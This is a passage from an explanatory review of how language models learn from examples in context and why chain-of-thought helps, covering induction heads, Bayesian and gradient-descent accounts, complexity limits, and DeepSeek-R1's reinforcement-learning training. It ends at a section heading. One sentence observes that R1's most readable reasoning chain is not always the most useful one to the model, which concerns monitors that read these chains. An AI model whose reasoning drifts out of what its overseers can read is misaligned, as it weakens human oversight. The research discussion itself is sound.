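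Better evidence of new rules comes from Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They gave models sums that were all too high by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by "3+3=". A model that has picked up the rule answers 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and the best were nearly perfect after eight examples. The researchers traced the process in Gemma-2, a nine-billion-weight model, and proposed the following explanation:

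1. At the equals sign in "1+1=3", the model has already computed the usual answer, 2. The next token is 3, and previous-token heads record the mismatch there.
2. At the last equals sign, "function induction heads" attend to the earlier answers, retrieve the recorded difference and add the instruction to go one higher.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, and the model outputs 7.

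The mechanism is structured like an induction head, but it copies an operation instead of a token. To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on a prompt with normal sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. Each function induction head contributed only part of the operation. For example, one raised the probability of the next number up, and another lowered the probability of the original number. In Llama 2, none of these heads were among the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues had found. The same mechanism also helped with addition in base 8. The rule for the altered sums was new as a whole, but the model built it from two operations it already had, addition and adding one.

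Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers from scratch to study recognition and learning under full control. The training data came from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The model saw part of a sequence and had to predict the next state.

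When the training data contained few chains, the model memorised their tables. It used the sequence to form an internal representation of the chain, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, and retrieved the matching probabilities from its weights. This method needs only a short sequence but fails on new chains. When the training data contained many chains, an induction head looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and the model predicted from those frequencies. This method also works on new chains. With an intermediate number of chains, the model first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorisation. A model's ability to learn from context can therefore get worse during training even while its predictions on the training data improve.

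In these small transformers, the induction head handles new chains, whereas Yang and colleagues found that induction heads in language models overlap mostly with recognition heads. The difference is probably due to the tasks. An induction head copies what came after an earlier match, which is the information needed to make a prediction in a Markov chain. In a list of labelled reviews, every label comes after the same word or colon, so copying shows which labels are possible but not which one is right.

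### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model trained only to predict text can use examples at all. Their answer is that sentences in a document usually have something in common, and a model that infers it will predict the rest better. In a collection of short biographies, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same kind of inference leads to "Polish". Xie and colleagues call the shared property a concept and write the prediction as

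$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each possible concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, the weight shifts to the concept that fits them best.

Suppose a model considers only two possibilities for some film reviews, that the labels are normal or that they are flipped, and gives flipping a prior probability of 0.01. It then sees several examples with the wrong label. Such an example has a probability of 0.9 if the labels are flipped and 0.1 if they are normal but contain occasional mistakes, so it is nine times likelier under flipping. After $n$ of these examples, the probability of flipping is

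$$P(\text{flipped} \mid n) = \frac{0.01 \times 9^n}{0.01 \times 9^n + 0.99}.$$

| Examples seen | Probability that labels are flipped | Probability of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |

The last column averages over both possibilities. After two examples, it is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46. A model could instead select the more probable hypothesis, an alternative that *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) considers. That model would still treat the labels as normal after two examples, then switch abruptly after three. With a prior of 0.0001, reaching the same confidence would take about two more examples. A low prior may be why models need many examples before they give up the usual meaning of a label.

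Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and produces the tokens. It also assumes that the model has learned this mixture perfectly and that the mixture includes the concept behind the prompt. Finally, the examples must provide enough evidence to outweigh the unnatural jumps between them, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which would be rare in a real biography.

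Like the proof by Wies and colleagues, this one covers only what is already in the mixture, so it mainly explains task recognition. If a concept has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero however many examples the model sees. The theory can explain the off-by-one sums only if pretraining gave the model a hypothesis such as "add the numbers, then add one". Nobody knows the full set of hypotheses in a real language model or their priors, so it is easy to choose values that fit a result after the fact. The simple calculation above also gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but order affects real models. Xie and colleagues also saw order effects in small models trained on artificial data. The theory does not explain why, in the same experiments, larger models used examples better even when they were no better at predicting the training text.

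### The gradient-descent account

Gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the same result during a forward pass without changing its own weights.

Their basic case is linear regression, where the task is to find a matrix $W$ such that $Wx$ is close to $y$ for $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes $W$ by

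$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ after this step is

$$\Delta W\,x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

This formula has the form of attention. The value for each example is its output $y_i$, and the weight is $x_i^{\top}x$, which measures how well the example's input matches the new one. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4. The formula gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double the input". With most step sizes, one step would not give the exact answer, but further layers can carry out further steps.

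Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer on many regression problems. Its error was identical to that of one step of gradient descent, and its predictions were almost the same. The result depends on three simplifications: the layer leaves out softmax, the function that normally makes attention weights add up to one; each token contains both an input and its output; and all the training problems are of the kind used in the test. In a later experiment, a preceding layer learned to combine separate inputs and outputs, which removed the need for paired tokens. The researchers expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in larger transformers.

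Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected to applying the gradient-descent account to full-size language models in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The construction shows that some set of weights can imitate gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text leads to those weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the weight matrices would have to be zero, and far fewer are zero in the real matrices. The construction's weights also depend on the number of examples in the prompt, whereas a real model handles any number with the same weights.

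Another difficulty is that the order of the examples matters in a prompt but not in ordinary gradient descent, which averages the error over all of them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) argues that gradient descent also becomes sensitive to order if it is applied to the examples one after another. This answers the objection in principle, but Shen and colleagues also compared examples in a prompt with actual gradient-descent training on LLaMA-7B, and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

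The formula from Xiong and colleagues shows that examples can act like a change of weights without gradient descent. Scaling and shifting the heads' outputs has exactly the same effect as temporarily changing the weight matrix and constant term that the layer applies to those outputs. This holds for every prompt, whether or not the change reduces an error.

### Which accounts compete

The Bayesian account and the research on attention heads are mostly compatible because they describe the same process at different levels. The Bayesian formula specifies what a model should predict from its examples, but not which parts of the network compute the prediction. Xie and colleagues even found in-context learning in LSTMs, an older type of network without transformer-style attention. Gibson and colleagues connected the two levels by matching each stage of their small transformers' behaviour to a Bayesian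 predictor and then finding the components that computed it.

Gradient descent is a procedure for reaching a prediction, so it can be compatible with the Bayesian account. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the hidden concept can be the weight matrix of a regression problem. Gradient descent would then be one way to estimate that matrix.

Other claims compete. Induction heads and function-vector heads cannot both be the main source of few-shot accuracy in the same model on the same task, and the removal experiments favour function-vector heads in models with more than a billion weights. Gradient descent and task vectors are rival explanations of how full-size models handle simple word tasks. The evidence for task vectors is stronger because it comes from experiments on pretrained language models, while the closest matches to gradient descent come from small transformers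 trained on regression. Llama 2 used a separate set of heads for off-by-one sums, which suggests that neither explanation covers every task. The largest model in any of these experiments had 70 billion weights, so it is uncertain how much each mechanism contributes in the strongest models of 2026.

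## Why writing out steps improves answers

The mechanisms described so far work within a single forward pass. A chain of thought adds more passes before the answer, each with new text to work from. Researchers first found by experiment that this helps. They later proposed that written steps let a model do more operations in sequence and connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text.

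### From scratchpads to self-consistency

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering (*Show Your Work*). They chose tasks that a person would also want to work out on paper, such as adding long numbers or finding what a short Python program returns. When evaluating polynomials, a model fine-tuned to answer directly got 31.8% right, compared with 50.7% for one fine-tuned to write out the steps first. With a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model scored 8.8% answering directly and 20.1% writing out the steps.

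Wei and colleagues relied on the prompt alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their eight examples raised the score of the 540-billion-weight PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion weights gained nothing or got worse, because they wrote fluent chains that made no sense. The researchers also tried other kinds of example on LaMDA, a 137-billion-weight model:

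| What the examples contained | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 |

Having the model write dots before its answer gave it extra tokens but did not help. Reasoning written after the answer did not help either, so the benefit of writing out steps did not come only from activating relevant knowledge.

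Kojima's sentence "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. It did not improve accuracy on common-sense questions. The method calls the model twice. The first call produces the chain, and the second adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer that a program can read.

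All these methods produce one chain, usually by greedy decoding. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws several chains at random for the same question, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With $m$ chains that end in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a].$$

If five chains for the pen delivery end in 19, 24, 19, 14 and 19, the method returns 19, the most common answer. This works because correct chains must end at the same number even when their steps differ, while incorrect chains tend to end at different numbers. Voting over 40 chains per question raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting doesn't help when most chains make the same mistake, and it multiplies the compute needed by the number of chains. It also requires answers that can be compared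 for equality, so it doesn't work for essays.

### Following a ball under cups

Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A model with 96 layers can therefore do at most 96 layers of sequential computation before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as adding width without depth. Writing a token does add depth, because the token computed at the last layer becomes input to the first layer on the next pass.

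Suppose five cups stand in a row, at positions 1 to 5, and someone moves them around:

```
The ball starts at position 2.
Swap 2 and 5. Swap 1 and 3. Swap 4 and 5.
Swap 1 and 4. Swap 2 and 3. Swap 1 and 5.
The ball is now at position
```

To answer immediately, the model has to produce the right number as its next token. It can't consider each swap separately, because the third matters only if the ball is at position 4 or 5 by then. It could combine neighbouring swaps in parallel. One round turns six swaps into three rearrangements, a second leaves two, and a third leaves one. Combining $n$ swaps takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so 1,000 swaps need 10 rounds and a million need 20. A long enough list will need more rounds than a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out.

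The alternative is to write down the position after every swap:

```
Swap 2 and 5: ball at 5.
Swap 1 and 3: ball at 5.
Swap 4 and 5: ball at 4.
Swap 1 and 4: ball at 1.
Swap 2 and 3: ball at 1.
Swap 1 and 5: ball at 5.
```

Each line depends only on the previous position and one swap, however long the list is. More swaps require more passes, but the only added difficulty within each pass is finding the right line.

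With two cups, the ball changes place at every swap, so its final place depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, and a network can count items at many positions at once. Three and four cups also have fixed-depth shortcuts, but they are more complicated. Five is the smallest number of cups for which nobody knows such a shortcut.

He and colleagues tested a closely related puzzle on small transformers trained from scratch. The input was a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to name their combined effect. Random guessing would be right about 1.7% of the time. Four-layer models that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were always right, even on lists of 128.

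Without a chain of thought, two-layer models failed on lists of 16 items and four-layer models on lists of 64, while eight-layer models still got 88.6% right at 64. The shallower models failed even though training had given all the models the correct running result at every position. On a long list, the two-, four- and eight-layer models kept the running result correct for about 8, 30 and 110 items, respectively.

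Models that wrote down only every second intermediate result, or fewer, did no better than guessing, which is worse than the explanation predicts. A four-layer model can follow about 30 items without writing out any steps, so it should be able to combine two at a time. The models probably failed because training didn't find a way to do this, not because a single pass can't compute it.

Large models also have trouble with the puzzle. A version by He and colleagues describes it in words, as an object turning between 60 orientations, and includes a table of what each rotation does. When Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, could write a full chain of thought, it got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without one, neither it nor the smaller models in its family ever got more than 3%.

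### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory makes the argument about depth precise by comparing a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve if their size grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. Their gates may take any number of inputs, and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

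William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the model stores its numbers with about $\log n$ bits of precision. The five-cup puzzle is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a constant-depth solution to it would give one for every problem in that class. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length.

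In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Guhao Feng and colleagues applied this reasoning to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. They proved that, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer. A transformer of constant size can solve both tasks if it writes out the steps.

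The same year, Merrill and Sabharwal related the length of the chain to the problems that a transformer can solve (*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*):

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | No more than TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

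A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the input once. The cup puzzle qualifies because the machine needs only one state for each position of the ball. The last two rows assume a small change in how the transformer normalises its hidden states.

Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a constant-depth circuit, as He and colleagues proved. Self-consistency therefore can't overcome the limit of a single pass by taking a vote over 40 direct answers, but it can by taking a vote over 40 chains of thought, because each chain may get longer as the problem grows.

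AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so it is now less safe to take for granted that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. This was still a conjecture in the latest research on transformers, by He and colleagues in September and by Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson in October (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and none of their headings concerns the two classes. On 25 November, Aaronson (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026) described more proofs, including long-sought lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, but none that separates TC⁰ from NC¹.

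A separation would have to cover threshold circuits of every constant depth and polynomial size. In March, Chen, Tal and Wang were still working on depth two in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026). The better-known P versus NP question was open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and proving that P and NP differ would not by itself establish the separation needed here.

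If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, theory could no longer rule out a one-pass solution to the cup puzzle. Long chains would still add power unless TC⁰ also equalled P, which would be a much greater surprise. If the model stores its numbers with a constant number of bits, the limit holds without any unproven assumption. A pass then falls into a weaker class, AC⁰, which provably can't determine whether a long list contains an odd number of ones, so it can't solve the puzzle even with two cups.

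The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't determine whether a particular model can follow six swaps, or sixty. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Altabaa and colleagues compared the performance of real transformers with seven theories of what one pass can do. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy. For example, telling odd from even is easy in TC⁰, but their small transformers could not fit the training data. A chain may therefore help on many tasks that one pass could handle in principle.

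### Joining facts that training keeps apart

Depth can't be the whole explanation, because steps sometimes help with questions that need only two of them. Take the question of which currency people use in the country where Chopin was born. Many texts connect Chopin with Poland, and many connect Poland with the zloty, but few mention Chopin and the zloty together. Let $x$ be Chopin, $z$ the country and $y$ the currency. If the currency depends on the composer only through the country, then

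$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x).$$

Suppose the model gives Poland a probability of 0.9 after "Chopin", and gives the zloty a probability of 0.9 after "Poland". If it writes the country first, it will answer "zloty" with a probability of at least 0.81. If it has to name the currency straight away, it must estimate $P(y \mid x)$ directly. Its training text contained almost no evidence for that, so it may give a currency that is common in general, such as the dollar.

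Ben Prystawski and colleagues developed this argument in *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023) and proved it for a simple case, in which the variables form a line and the only variables that appear together in the training data are neighbours. A model that learns such data perfectly still makes larger errors when it predicts a distant variable directly than when it works through the variables in between.

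Researchers trained a small transformer on artificial data with 100 variables. Each training sample contained only a few variables that were close to each other, and some pairs never appeared together. When the model was asked directly to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, its estimates were close to that variable's overall frequency. When it first generated the variables in between, its estimates came close to the true probabilities.

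The advantage largely vanished when every training sample showed all the variables, since the model could then learn the distant relationships directly. But a model that trained on local samples and wrote out steps needed much less training data to reach the same accuracy. It is harder to establish whether ordinary text has this local structure, though it seems plausible for facts about people and places, since most documents stick to one topic.

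The two reasons lead to different expectations. If depth is the obstacle, the benefit of a chain should grow with the number of dependent steps, and more training text won't remove that benefit. If the obstacle is a missing connection, a chain helps even when there are only two steps, and a single document that mentions Chopin and the zloty together could eliminate the benefit. The cup puzzle is purely a depth problem, because each swap is trivial and only the length of the list makes it hard.

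### Examples with invalid reasoning

If the steps do real work, one might expect wrong steps in the examples to do damage. Boshi Wang and colleagues tested this in 2022, in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, by rewriting the examples so that their reasoning was invalid. In the style of the earlier delivery task, such an example could read:

```
Delivery: 3 bags of 8 apples, 4 apples rotten
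Usable: 8 - 3 = 5. 5 x 4 = 20. The answer is 20.
```

Prompts with invalid reasoning steps kept more than 80–90% of the performance of prompts with valid ones. Whether the steps used material from the question and came in a sensible order mattered much more than whether they were valid.

This result is compatible with both explanations, because they concern the steps the model writes for the new question. Even when the examples were invalid, the models mostly wrote coherent reasoning of their own. The examples prompted them to work through the question before answering, and they could already do the arithmetic. Min and colleagues had found much the same with random labels, as task recognition would lead one to expect. The experiment doesn't show that a model can write wrong steps for the new question and still answer it correctly.

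In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with examples in which they had replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most cases, the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems hardly fell, and the largest, with 72 billion weights, sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. However, every prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so the models had a clear cue to do so even when the examples were gibberish. Intact examples still helped older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, reason better.

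### Meaningless filler tokens

Writing a row of dots did not improve LaMDA's answers, but in 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues found tasks where dots help (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*). In one, the model has to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Small transformers trained to write dots before the answer could do this for long lists, while the same kind of model could not when it answered immediately.

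Dots carry no intermediate results, so they can't add serial steps, but they do add positions, each of which gives the model another set of hidden states to compute with. The model can check whether one group of three adds up to zero without knowing the result for any other group, so it can split the checks across the extra positions. Filler tokens therefore help with calculations that divide into independent parts, but not with the cup puzzle, where each step depends on the one before. He and colleagues confirmed that filler can't supply serial steps. When they replaced the finished chains of their small transformers with filler, accuracy on the rearrangement puzzle fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing.

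Pfau and colleagues found that models have difficulty learning to use dots. Their transformers needed training on chains that broke the problem into independent parts, and commercial models of the time did not benefit from filler on ordinary benchmarks. But in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported that some recent models, answering without written reasoning, solved more mathematics problems when the prompt contained filler or repeated the question.

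Filler text is a poor substitute for a real chain of thought on most mathematics. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four open reasoning models finished their chains, then had to answer immediately with the text of the chain replaced by filler. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the harder AIME 2024 competition. Shuffling the chain's sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because one of them usually still stated the answer, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain.

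The largest of the four models solved about a third of the MATH-500 problems without a chain of thought, more than any of the other three. Writing out steps may or may not help on such problems, but the model can solve them without doing so.

### Where the gains lie

To find out which tasks benefit from a chain of thought, Zayne Sprague and colleagues collected results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets (*To CoT or Not to CoT?*, 2024). In the published results, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as manipulating strings, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, including common-sense questions and reading comprehension, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

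The same division appeared within MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain from chains came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that chains helped mostly with carrying it out. A program that executed the plan did better still, so an agent with a calculator or code interpreter may do better to call the tool than to write out the arithmetic.

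This pattern fits the argument about depth, since calculation and symbol manipulation consist of steps that depend on each other. It supports the statistical argument less well, because if that argument were right, we would also expect gains on factual questions that combine several topics. However, averages over broad categories may hide those gains, and a model trained on enough text will have seen many of the combinations directly.

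Retests on GSM8K show that the prompts themselves now matter less, even for mathematics. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
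| Eight worked examples from GSM8K | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight examples the model wrote itself, using the sentence | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

Kojima's sentence raised Llama's score by 14 points but the other two models' scores by only about 2, because those two usually write out steps without being told to. Llama, a general-purpose model, sometimes answers before writing them out. In a problem about mixing drinks, it first gave a wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct answer of 15 in its explanation, and then returned to 16. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, worked through the same problem in order and got it right.

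The worked examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 11 points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that they distract the model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style, which would explain why examples in its own style barely lowered its score. Some apparent benefits of examples come from how answers are graded. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for the dataset's answer marker, but 86.9% when a second prompt asked it for only the final number. Cheng and colleagues found a similar fault in common evaluation software. Once they corrected it, prompts without examples did as well as or better than few-shot prompts in most of their tests with recent models. Reasoning models have even less untapped ability for few-shot prompts to bring out.

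## Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

A developer can get a chain of thought by asking for one in the prompt or by choosing a model trained to write one. A prompted chain depends on text in the context window, so it may disappear when that text does. Without Kojima's sentence, for example, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gives its answer first. A reasoning model's habit of writing a chain is in its weights, so a prompt has less control over it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought after being told to answer directly when its effort setting was medium or higher. Developers choose that setting outside the prompt, and they cannot turn the model's thinking off completely.

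### How rewards shape a chain

OpenAI trained o1 and its successors "to think longer and harder about complex tasks", in the words of OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes R1, described its training in much more detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model and used reinforcement learning to turn it into R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. For each question, the training worked as follows:

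1. The model receives a problem that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single answer or a programming task with test cases. A fixed template tells it to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own markers.
2. The model writes 16 outputs, each with a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A program gives each output a reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. It does not grade the reasoning.
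4. The training algorithm makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

The size of each adjustment depends on the output's advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose all 16 outputs use the markers properly, so that only the answers cause their rewards to differ, and four answers are correct. Each correct output then has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem has a stronger effect. If all the outputs succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Other terms in the algorithm limit how much the model can change in one update.

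The advantage applies to the whole output, so a pointless detour in a successful chain is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training favors useful steps only because they appear more often in successful outputs, and this takes many attempts to have an effect. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, with multiple outputs per question, for a total of more than five million outputs.

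During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and self-consistency raised it to 86.7%. Its chains became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one chain, it stopped partway through some algebra and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues had not given it any demonstrations of this behavior, but the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues believe this text helped the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

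### Different selection pressures

When a model is prompted for a chain of thought, it predicts what text would follow the prompt. It learned to do this largely from explanations that people wrote for other people, and instruction tuning then favoured responses that people liked, so both stages favour text that looks like a good explanation. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead favours text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning.

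R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1 more readable, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of chains in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language, so if the question was in English, a chain with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, which suggests that the most readable chain is not always the most useful to the model, a concern for any monitor that reads these chains.

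Several kinds of training therefore shaped R1's chains of thought. The fine-tuned version scored 59.0% on AIME before any reinforcement learning, so imitation alone had already taught it a lot. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished model reached 79.8%. For general requests, Guo and colleagues had a second model grade the helpfulness of only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Their safety grading covered both the summary and the chain of thought.

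R1's outputs also allow a comparison between prompting and training. Cheng and colleagues put up to four solutions written by R1 into the prompts of three Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models did not start reflecting on their work as R1 does, and they were seldom more accurate than with no examples. Guo and colleagues trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and these models then reasoned better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The comparison is uneven because a training set can hold far more than four solutions, but it suggests that a few examples in a prompt are not enough to reproduce trained reasoning.

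### Examples in school mathematics

Many instruction-tuned models now write out steps for mathematics problems without being asked to, although they are not reasoning models like o1. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to training data full of step-by-step solutions. Worked examples might still help such models, but the evidence from school mathematics is that the examples mainly show the model how to format its answer.

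Cheng and colleagues traced part of the apparent benefit of examples to a mismatch between the prompts and the scoring. Their prompts asked models to put the final answer in a box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the output. With this software, examples raised scores on GSM8K. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the example questions with "xxx", and shrank again when they also replaced the solutions. The remaining phrase, "So the answer is", still helped, though it contains no mathematics. When they removed that as well, scores fell to the zero-shot level.

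Using corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing eight examples for GSM8K and for MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Most results were no better than those without examples. Changing the number of examples occasionally helped, but only by about 0.2%. This fits their finding that replacing half the tokens in the examples usually reduced strong models' accuracy only slightly.

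They conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples. They support this by showing that Qwen2.5-7B gave the examples little attention, but even a small attention weight can pass on information. Their error counts also suggest that the examples had some influence. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding the examples therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong.

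Weaker models still gain from examples even when the scoring ignores format. Accuracy rose considerably for LLaMA3.2-1B and for two older models with about 7 billion weights, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. The newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples, despite being much smaller than the two older models, so size can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned these patterns of reasoning in training.

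Pushkin and colleagues found that examples could do more harm. With examples from the dataset, Mathstral never solved more than 74.2% of GSM8K problems, whatever the number of examples and however the researchers extracted the answer. With the question alone, it scored almost ten points higher, which also beat the 77.1% its developer had reported. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, needed a cue. Dataset examples raised its score to at most 80.3%, slightly below its score with Kojima's sentence.

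For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's text gives 83.4% as the highest score with dataset examples, but its table of results includes a score of 87.6% with four. The question alone scored 88.6%, so the best set of examples cost the model one point, not five. The same table shows how a change in format can look like better reasoning:

| Examples in Qwen2.5's prompt | Correct when a program looks for the answer marker (%) | No valid answer found by the program (%) | Correct when a second prompt asks for the number (%) |
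|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 96.5 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 16.1 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 84.5 |

Both scores in each row come from the same solutions. The 16 examples taught the model to put the dataset's marker before its answer, which raised the program's scores even though the model's accuracy on the problems fell slightly.

An instruction describing the marker solved the format problem with one example, but it reduced the number of correct solutions, and the second prompt's score fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. Pushkin and colleagues consider such format rules a distraction, in addition to the unfamiliar style of the examples. A model that already writes out its steps gains little from the examples to offset these distractions.

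Both groups tested fairly small or older open models, and only on mathematics. Pushkin and colleagues also chose their examples at random, so better-chosen ones might have done less harm.

### Telling a reasoning model to think

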